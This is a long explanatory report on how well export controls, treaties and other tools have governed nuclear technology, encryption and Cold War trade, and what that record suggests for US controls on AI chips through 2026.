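# Governance tools for dangerous technologies: what has worked, and what the evidence shows for AI

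## What it means for a governance tool to have worked

A governance tool is a rule, agreement or institution meant to change how people make, spread or use a technology. Governments, companies and scientific bodies have built such tools for nuclear energy, chemicals, medicines, aircraft and genetic engineering, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them belong to one of seven kinds:

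- Export controls oblige a seller to get permission before sending a listed good, piece of software or technology to a foreign place or person.
- Licensing makes official approval a condition of building, selling or operating something, as with nuclear reactors and new medicines.
- Bans forbid an activity outright. Stop orders halt one that has already begun, sometimes only until somebody has studied the risk.
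- Treaties bind states to limits or duties, but only the states that agree to join.
- Under self-regulation, an industry or a scientific community writes its own rules and polices them itself.
- Disclosure duties require companies to report test results, accidents or other facts to an authority or to the public.
- Liability lets injured people recover money from whoever caused the harm, which gives makers a reason to take care beforehand.

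Proposals for governing AI use the same kinds of tools. *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the research literature, lists temporary and permanent pauses, licensing regimes, safety practices inside companies, controls on the inputs to AI, and new bilateral and multilateral agreements.

### The four-step yardstick

A governance tool can work in four senses: people adopt it, those it covers comply, they behave differently because of it, and less harm follows. People who argue about whether a tool worked often have different senses in mind. One side may point to the countries that signed a treaty, while the other points to the harm that still occurs.

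Scholars of international law have argued over these distinctions for decades. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as a match between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule brings about the desired change in behaviour. It leaves out whether the underlying problem improved, because so many other things affect the problem. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022), a review of 147 articles, found that some scholars call an agreement effective only if it solves the problem that prompted it. The yardstick treats changing behaviour and solving the problem as separate tests, since a tool can change behaviour without reducing the harm it was meant to prevent.

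The international whaling treaties show that a tool can be adopted and complied with yet achieve nothing else. For most of their history, the treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Raustiala describes compliance as nearly perfect and the effect on behaviour as close to nil. Chayes and Chayes (1993) report in *On Compliance* that the parties kept to the quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Even the record of compliance was partly false, as evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data, and it may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin.

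A rule can also work when many people break it. Most drivers break speed limits, yet the limits seem to slow traffic down. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the ozone standard in US air-quality law, but its days over the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, and Raustiala attributes part of the drop to the law. *How compliance understates effectiveness* therefore treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, on which a rule can score high or low in any combination.

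A governance tool can also change behaviour in the wrong direction. In 1939 the émigré physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission, and some journals cooperated. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that the leading American journal was publishing fewer fission papers, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the matter seriously.

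### What would have happened anyway

Claiming that a tool changed behaviour or reduced harm means comparing the world with a counterfactual, in which the tool did not exist but everything else was the same. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but a natural experiment occasionally provides something close to it. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months, and most of those drivers came from out of state. The old limit had therefore been restraining a small minority of motorists.

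The analyst usually has to guess what would have happened without the tool, which is difficult partly because states and firms tend to accept rules they would have followed anyway. Countries that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol promised to cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes much acid rain, but most earlier statistical studies found that the protocol itself had made no difference. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, tried a better comparison by matching each ratifying country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. Five years after 1980, the protocol's baseline year, emissions were 23% below those of the synthetic controls, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant when counted from 1987, the year the protocol entered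 into force.

Isaksen prefers the earlier date because a 1979 framework convention had already singled out sulphur, so governments could expect binding targets and had reason to start early. This is plausible, but the whole gap had opened by 1985, when countries met to agree the protocol, and she acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been the readiest to ratify. The same data therefore support a large effect or almost none, depending on the start year the analyst picks.

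Other causes act at the same time as the tool. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped producing, and therefore polluting. An evaluator who looked only at emissions would have credited the treaties. Isaksen therefore dropped those countries from the sample, along with Germany and the former Yugoslavia. An analyst can do this with a few dozen countries, but not with a single event, such as the absence of a third world war.

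### Why a quiet decade is weak evidence

The remaining difficulty is that the worst harms are rare, and a little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a certain disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

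0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that a government introduces a tool that halves the risk, to 0.5% a year:

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

A decade without a disaster is likely whether or not the tool works. Someone who began with even odds that the tool halves the risk or does nothing should be about 51% confident that it works after such a decade. At these rates, it would take nearly 600 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the tool by twenty to one. At least one disaster during the decade would be stronger evidence, though far from decisive, and should lower the same person's confidence from 50% to about 34%.

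The tool can still be important even though nobody could see its effect in the record. If the disaster would kill a million people, cutting its chance from 1% to 0.5% a year saves 5,000 lives a year on average.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial turns up no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule of thumb for this, the "rule of three". If nothing happens in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). The rule can also be used to check confident claims about nuclear weapons. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, counts the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 among the "unequivocal successes" of nuclear governance. If we treat each of the 81 years since then as one case with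 a constant risk, the record is compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3.7%. At that rate, a nuclear attack would be more likely than not within two decades. The true figure may be far lower, but the absence of attacks alone cannot establish that, let alone that governance is the reason.

Even for ordinary wars, which are much more common, it takes a long time to tell whether a lull is more than luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examines the "long peace", the scarcity of large wars since 1945, using a model in which wars break out at the historical rate of one every 1.91 years. In the postwar pattern, a large war occurs every 12.8 years on average. That pattern would have to continue for about a century beyond 2003, when the data end, before a statistician could rule out luck by the usual standard.

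The harm question is even harder to answer for AI, because officials write AI rules before anyone can observe the results, and many AI harms are hard to observe at all. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) therefore proposes examining preconditions of protection: whether a rule names a harm, whether anybody tracks it, whether complaints reach an office, and whether that office can enforce a correction. These checks are sensible, and an evaluator can make them now, but a rule could pass all of them without reducing the harm.

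### What a tool can get hold of

Whether a tool can work depends a good deal on the technology. An export control requires something that a seller ships, and a treaty requires governments that fear the same outcome. Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which people often cite as models for AI. These technologies differ mainly in four features.

The most obvious difference between these technologies is whether they are physical or copyable. Nuclear governance came to focus on fissile material, test explosions and delivery systems, because a leak of secret knowledge can't be undone and a determined state can rediscover the knowledge anyway. Encryption is mathematics and software, and US export controls failed to keep it from the users who most wanted it. The Internet's protocols are just as intangible, but the network runs on machines located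 in particular countries, so governments kept some control. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and human subjects, which are subject to strict laboratory and clinical rules.

The number of suppliers also matters. Few organisations have the resources for a nuclear programme, whereas a competent programmer can write encryption software. When a handful of suppliers control an input or stage of production, it is a chokepoint, and restricting it restricts everyone downstream.

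Technologies also differ in how visible their use is. Other states can detect a nuclear test but not an edited embryo. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, the result of work that breached Chinese regulations. Some fellow researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

Agreement about the danger may matter most. In the 1970s a fairly small community of biologists agreed on what might go wrong with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They called a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and researchers kept to it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, settled on safeguards. When editing human embryos became possible four decades later, more parties and more money were involved, the dispute was about ethics as much as safety, and leading scientists split over whether to have a moratorium.

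Agreement also takes time to form, and the technology keeps developing in the meantime. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, its design is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are clear, the design is hard to change. The Internet's early designers saw no obvious threat to human safety, and later governments had to accept many of their choices.

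AI has separable parts, which differ on these features. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well. Training takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models, and laws often define them by how much compute their training used. A developer can keep a finished model closed, holding the weights on its own servers and answering users' requests over a network, or release it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

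| | Chips | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or copyable | Physical | Copyable, but the developer holds the files | Copyable, and anyone may hold a copy |
| Suppliers | Very few for the most advanced | Few at the frontier | Few original developers, any number of holders |
| Visibility of use | Large data centres are hard to hide, single chips easy | The developer can monitor requests | Nobody has an overview |
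| Possible hold | Control over sale and shipment | Rules for a known company | Rules before release, since no one can recall the files |

Chips are thus somewhat like uranium, and open-weight models somewhat like encryption software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two limits to the uranium parallel from earlier work on compute. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart. Once a model's weights are public, controlling the chips used to train it comes too late for that model. Vermeer adds that if people could one day build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, controlling specialised hardware might not work at all.

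In 2024, Vermeer found no consensus among AI researchers about the technology's danger comparable to the one about recombinant DNA in 1975. He noted that a 2023 call for a pause in AI development had gone unheeded, even by many of its signatories. He concluded that nuclear governance is a reasonable model if AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical inputs. If AI proves dangerous but cheap to build, he considered the norms and shared institutions of genetic engineering a better guide than the controls on encryption.

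Many critics reject this kind of reasoning altogether. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, collects the critics' objections: a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology, developed largely by private firms, hard to detect, fast-changing and subject to deep disagreement about its risks. Another objection is that nuclear history happened only once, and one case is not enough to distinguish what caused an outcome from what merely came before it.

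Hatz replies that much of the analogy's usefulness doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Their differences can also be instructive, as when we find that an inspection system designed for uranium would fail on software. This is a fair defense of using the analogy for warnings. It is a weaker defense of recommending a tool because it succeeded elsewhere, since that argument requires the technologies to be similar. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so they aren't a representative sample. They can show how a tool became established or lost its influence, but not how often either happens.

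## Export controls before AI: Cold War technology, nuclear supplies and encryption

Governments have restricted exports of two of the technologies compared above, nuclear equipment and encryption software. During the Cold War, Western governments also restricted exports of much of the advanced machinery that the Soviet bloc wanted to buy. The United States had dropped most of its encryption controls by 2000. The nuclear and Cold War controls lasted for decades, and people still argue about how much they achieved.

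### How an export control operates

An export control starts with a list of the goods, software and know-how that officials want to keep from certain buyers, usually described by technical performance. In the 1980s, Western companies could not sell the Soviet Union a machine tool that moved along three or more independent axes. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons. The Commerce Department, today through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

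A company that wants to ship a listed item applies for a licence, stating what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. Licensing officers check whether the item fits its description and whether the end user is genuine and likely to use the item as stated. A company that ships without a licence, or gets one by lying, risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its right to export. Under a provision of the U.S. Code about allied countries, an effective system needs penalties heavy enough to deter violations, reviewers with technical expertise, and trained officers with authority to investigate.

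A buyer in a friendly country can still resell what it bought, so American law requires US permission for many re-exports. The law also covers some foreign-made products that contain American components or technology. Buyers can get around the control list by choosing a slightly different item that does the same job. To prevent this, some governments have a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a weapons programme.

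### CoCom and the Soviet computer gap

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. In the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and each enforced the rules under its own law. The secretariat had about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Of the 17 eventual members, only the United States controlled re-exports, according to *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry).

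The Soviet Union did stay behind in computing. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a declassified CIA assessment, compared when equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers. The Soviet lag was three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disk drives. Soviet engineers adapted many American chips, and the versions the CIA's analysts could date came four to seven years after the originals. Production volume was an even bigger problem. Companies in the non-communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

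The embargo did not necessarily cause this lag, though. The CIA's list of causes includes rigid central planning, secrecy that kept engineers from learning about one another's work, quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control over information, but it does not include export controls.

For example, a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete plant in Yerevan, Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, an expensive but radiation-resistant kind of storage. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making plated-wire memory itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, apparently because the Soviet metals were poor.

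The same analysts nevertheless expected that complete factories or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps, at least for a while. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies study of the US control system, took a similar view. Its panel thought that taking apart Western products to copy them was generally unproductive for things like dense memory chips, but that a few pieces of "keystone" equipment, which produce other hardware in quantity, could help the Soviets a great deal. The panel put the Soviets 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology, and doubted that an influx of Western technology would close much of the gap as long as the West kept innovating. CoCom probably lengthened a lag that Soviet planning would have produced anyway, but neither assessment estimates by how many years.

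CoCom's effect on Soviet behaviour is easier to see. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the "Farewell" papers, Soviet documents about the effort to acquire Western technology. Moscow had set aside the equivalent of well over $1 billion for 1980 alone to collect documents, blueprints and equipment. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of what they targeted and eventually acquired was under some form of Western security control. The panel took the papers as evidence that controls slowed the Soviets down and raised the price. The papers also suggest that a determined buyer could get a great deal. Much of what the Soviets acquired then went to waste. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

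The controls also cost Western exporters money. Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, written for the same panel, put the direct cost to the US economy at $9.3 billion in 1985, with 188,000 jobs lost. Lost sales to communist countries made up only $1.4 billion of that. Lost sales to other Western countries came to $5.9 billion, partly because the American rules were stricter and more complicated than competitors'. Most of the cost fell on low- and medium-grade goods, which foreign companies could often supply too and whose diversion mattered least.

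Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the study, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. In support of strict controls, the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cited a 1985 Pentagon estimate that technology leaks cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. Because that estimate covers the damage from goods that got through, it is a reason for stopping the leaks but little evidence of how much harm the existing controls had prevented.

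The most notorious leak came from companies in two allied countries. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, supplied a Soviet trading organisation with four milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to track. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, provided the computers that guided the machines. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the machines worked on nine axes at once, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a permitted model that worked on two. Kongsberg told its own government that the computers were for less sophisticated machinery. Both governments followed their licensing procedures and approved the exports on the basis of this false information. Four more machines followed in 1983.

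Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the true figure was largely unknown. The Toshiba machines can't have been the only cause, because Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, compared with the about $28 million it had earned from the eight machines.

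By the four-step yardstick, CoCom did well on adoption, but compliance was uneven. It changed what the Soviets bought and how much they paid, though its effect on Western security remains a matter of judgement.

### Nuclear suppliers and the Khan network

Nuclear supplier controls had a narrower target. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which a country can make with gas centrifuges, or plutonium, which it can extract by reprocessing used reactor fuel. The Zangger Committee, a group of governments that met to work out which exports the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered, drew up the first common list. Its members agreed to sell listed items only under safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that the buyer is not diverting them to weapons. The list was short, and France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty.

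In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with Canadian and American technology, including a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. The United States responded by bringing together seven suppliers, among them France and the Soviet Union, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to argue that the group remained incomplete for more than a decade. Members quickly agreed on a list of specifically nuclear equipment, but France refused to make sales conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and the Carter administration was more interested in stopping reprocessing. The full group did not meet between 1977 and 1991, and it had settled nothing about dual-use goods.

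Pakistan exploited that omission. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, passed on centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO in 1974 and returned to Pakistan the next year to run its programme. He bought through URENCO's own supply chain and mostly chose items with ordinary industrial uses. These included inverters, which control the power supply to electric motors. High-frequency inverters can also drive centrifuges.

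British officials knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. With the NSG dormant, they asked manufacturers to stop selling them, decided in 1978 to put inverters under British export control, and approached other governments one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges in 1978.

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, attributes part of the failure to inadequate implementation of controls in Malaysia and South Africa. Agreements among suppliers can do little about a workshop or broker in a country with weak enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) expected this problem to grow as nuclear companies outsourced more manufacturing and more sales went through middlemen in states outside the NSG.

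The controls had some successes too. Under American pressure, France told Pakistan in 1977 that it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant, and Pakistan pursued enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Khan had already started work on enrichment, so it's hard to say how much the cancellation delayed the programme. The NSG reconvened after the discovery that Iraq had bought equipment from Western companies for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 it adopted a dual-use list and made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of new supply.

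President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Export controls can't be the whole explanation, because he also notes that dozens of countries are able to build or acquire such weapons, and a shortage of equipment can't be what restrains those countries.

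Other evidence suggests that foreign supply does matter. Countries that took part in international technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle were considerably more likely to have weapons programmes, although a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek such help. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* reports that imports diverted from peaceful uses played a prominent role in the known cases of proliferation.

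Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. The British archives give his conclusion some support, since officials included Pakistan in a list of countries that could make inverters if they wished. Pakistan still turned to European suppliers, presumably because buying was quicker than building. Kemp's evidence is about whether controls can stop a country, and they could still delay it by several years.

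The record may also omit some successes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt existing weapons programmes. He argues that the threat of sanctions deterred other governments from ever starting a programme, and that these cases were not counted. Export controls could have discouraged some governments in the same way, but the effect would be just as hard to detect.

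### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possibilities that an eavesdropper has to try. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the usual American method, had 56-bit keys. A 128-bit key allows far more possibilities:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2⁷² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹

A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

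The US government restricted the export of strong encryption to keep it from foreign adversaries and criminals. In 1996 it offered a compromise that let companies export products of any strength if they included key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, to give them time to develop products that had it.

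US export controls did not stop foreign companies from selling strong encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries at the end of 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and it went on to win half the European market.

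Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey, and the survey listed products without measuring how many people used them. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed. The controls therefore did affect what people used. The two agencies also acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, which opposed the controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. The controls probably held back ordinary customers who used whatever came with their browser, while someone with a serious reason to hide could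 get a strong foreign product.

Copying made encryption software even harder to control, because once a program was on a foreign server, anyone could download it, and there was no further shipment to license. Opponents also challenged the rules in court on free-speech grounds, and members of Congress introduced bills to loosen them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products, whatever the key length, after a technical review. By the time of the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, only code-breaking tools and products that let customers add their own encryption still needed a licence.

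### What separated the three cases

| | CoCom | Nuclear suppliers | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A group of allied countries, with growing competition from outside | Few for complete plants, many for dual-use parts | Hundreds of companies worldwide |
| Agreement among them | Broad on the aim, weak on enforcement | Partial until 1992, broader afterwards | Most producing countries had some controls, but US rules were stricter |
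| Physical bulk | From small chips to huge machines | Large plants, small parts | None |
| Time to find a substitute | Years, while the technology kept improving | Years for a first centrifuge plant | Almost none |

Export controls can fail even for very heavy equipment. Each of Toshiba's four 1981 machines weighed over 220 tonnes, and all of them left Japan with official approval. Having few suppliers helps more than bulk does, because fewer governments have to agree and fewer companies need watching. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a range of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the NSG's list, compared with one to three companies at many stages of the AI chip supply chain. Having few suppliers is still not enough if one refuses to cooperate, as France did in the 1970s.

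CoCom's export controls slowed adversaries' technological development but did not stop them from acquiring technology, as the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 paper on AI controls, notes. Delay was much of what CoCom was meant to achieve, although critics often say that export controls do nothing more. In a 1987 statement in the Reagan Library archives, the White House described CoCom's purpose as protecting the West's technological edge in weapons. If controls delay a rival's access to each new generation of a technology by five years, the rival always has worse equipment, as long as the leader keeps advancing.

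A nuclear weapons programme only has to succeed once, and a 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium. Delaying a programme is therefore valuable only if something else happens in the meantime, such as a change of government, a diplomatic deal or the discovery of a secret plant. Monitoring trade can help uncover secret plants, as when British officials learned from the inverter orders that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Export controls on encryption could cause hardly any delay, because a good foreign product was already on sale.

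Controls can also give the target a reason to build its own version, which shortens the delay. The National Academies panel, however, suspected that Soviet reliance on outdated Western equipment was widening the gap with the West, particularly in computing. If so, a leaky embargo may have held Soviet engineers back more than a tight one, which would have forced them to design more for themselves.

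## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls against China's AI industry, restricting sales of both the chips used to train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. As with CoCom, the aim is to keep a rival some years behind. The supply chain is much narrower than any that CoCom had to police. But the US government has repeatedly changed how much it allows companies to sell, and many chips have reached China illegally.

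### Where the supply chain narrows

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. One company, usually Nvidia in the United States, designs the circuit with software that comes mostly from three suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuit onto silicon and makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside it and supply data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. A server company then installs the finished chips, commonly eight to a machine.

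The factories depend on even fewer suppliers. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon, and a shorter wavelength gives a finer pattern. Only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the shortest wavelength in commercial use. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, but every extra exposure costs money and adds another chance of a defect. American and Japanese companies dominate the markets for most of the other tools, which etch, coat and inspect the silicon.

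The United States, the Netherlands and Japan can therefore deny a chip factory most of what it needs for leading-edge production. American law also reaches TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to chips made abroad with certain American software or equipment, and every advanced factory uses some.

Equipment controls should be easier to enforce than chip controls. A handful of companies build lithography machines, which are enormous and usually kept running by the maker's own engineers. Finished servers go to many buyers in dozens of countries, who can resell them or rent them out. Most of the known leaks have involved chips rather than equipment.

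### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that met two thresholds at once. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing score had to reach 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. For Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, it is:

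312 × 16 = 4,992

The rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including processors of the "16/14-nanometre" generation or better. It required Americans to get a licence before helping such factories.

Nvidia soon slowed the data links of its chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them legally in China as the A800 and H800. The H800's processing score was 15,832, more than three times the threshold, but a chip needed a licence only if its data-link speed also met the threshold.

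The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), one of its two rules of 25 October 2023, revised the equipment controls. The other dropped the data-link condition and renamed the score "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance per square millimetre was high. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400. The requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below the lower tier's threshold.

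Allied governments also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. Japan imposed controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment the same year. The allies agree much more closely than France and the other nuclear suppliers did in the 1970s, though the American rules have usually gone further than the Dutch and Japanese ones.

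In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security placed high-bandwidth memory under export controls and extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment. It made both changes in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

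The next rule came after Huawei, the Chinese company that makes Ascend AI chips, obtained TSMC-made silicon through another TSMC customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the total at more than two million pieces. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packager, or the chip's own specifications, show otherwise.

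On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips freely. Most other countries would have been subject to quotas, with a basic allowance of 790 million TPP per country through 2027 (about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips). The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which therefore failed the first step of the four-step yardstick.

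Policy on direct sales to China then changed repeatedly. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and agreed in August that Nvidia would give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a 25% cut for the government. In January 2026 BIS formally switched from presuming refusal to judging applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

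| Nvidia chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Legal until late 2023 because of its slower data links |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025, then stopped, then allowed again |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limit |

The change let China apply for the H200, a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has exactly the processing score that led BIS to block sales of the H800 to China in 2023. Officials could defend the change by pointing out that the most advanced American chips were by then more than twice as fast.

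### Renting chips and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could lawfully rent them. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was among the firms that put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

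The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, largely ends the arrangement. It restricts the supply of chips, although people often describe it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so sellers cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

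Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across a data centre or several linked ones. In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

About 333 of the faster B200 chips would reach the threshold, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a total of 32 million TPP. A developer could still rent enough chips to run experiments or a modest service without triggering the rule, but not enough to repeat that training run at the same speed.

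The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and may face restrictions if they don't. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

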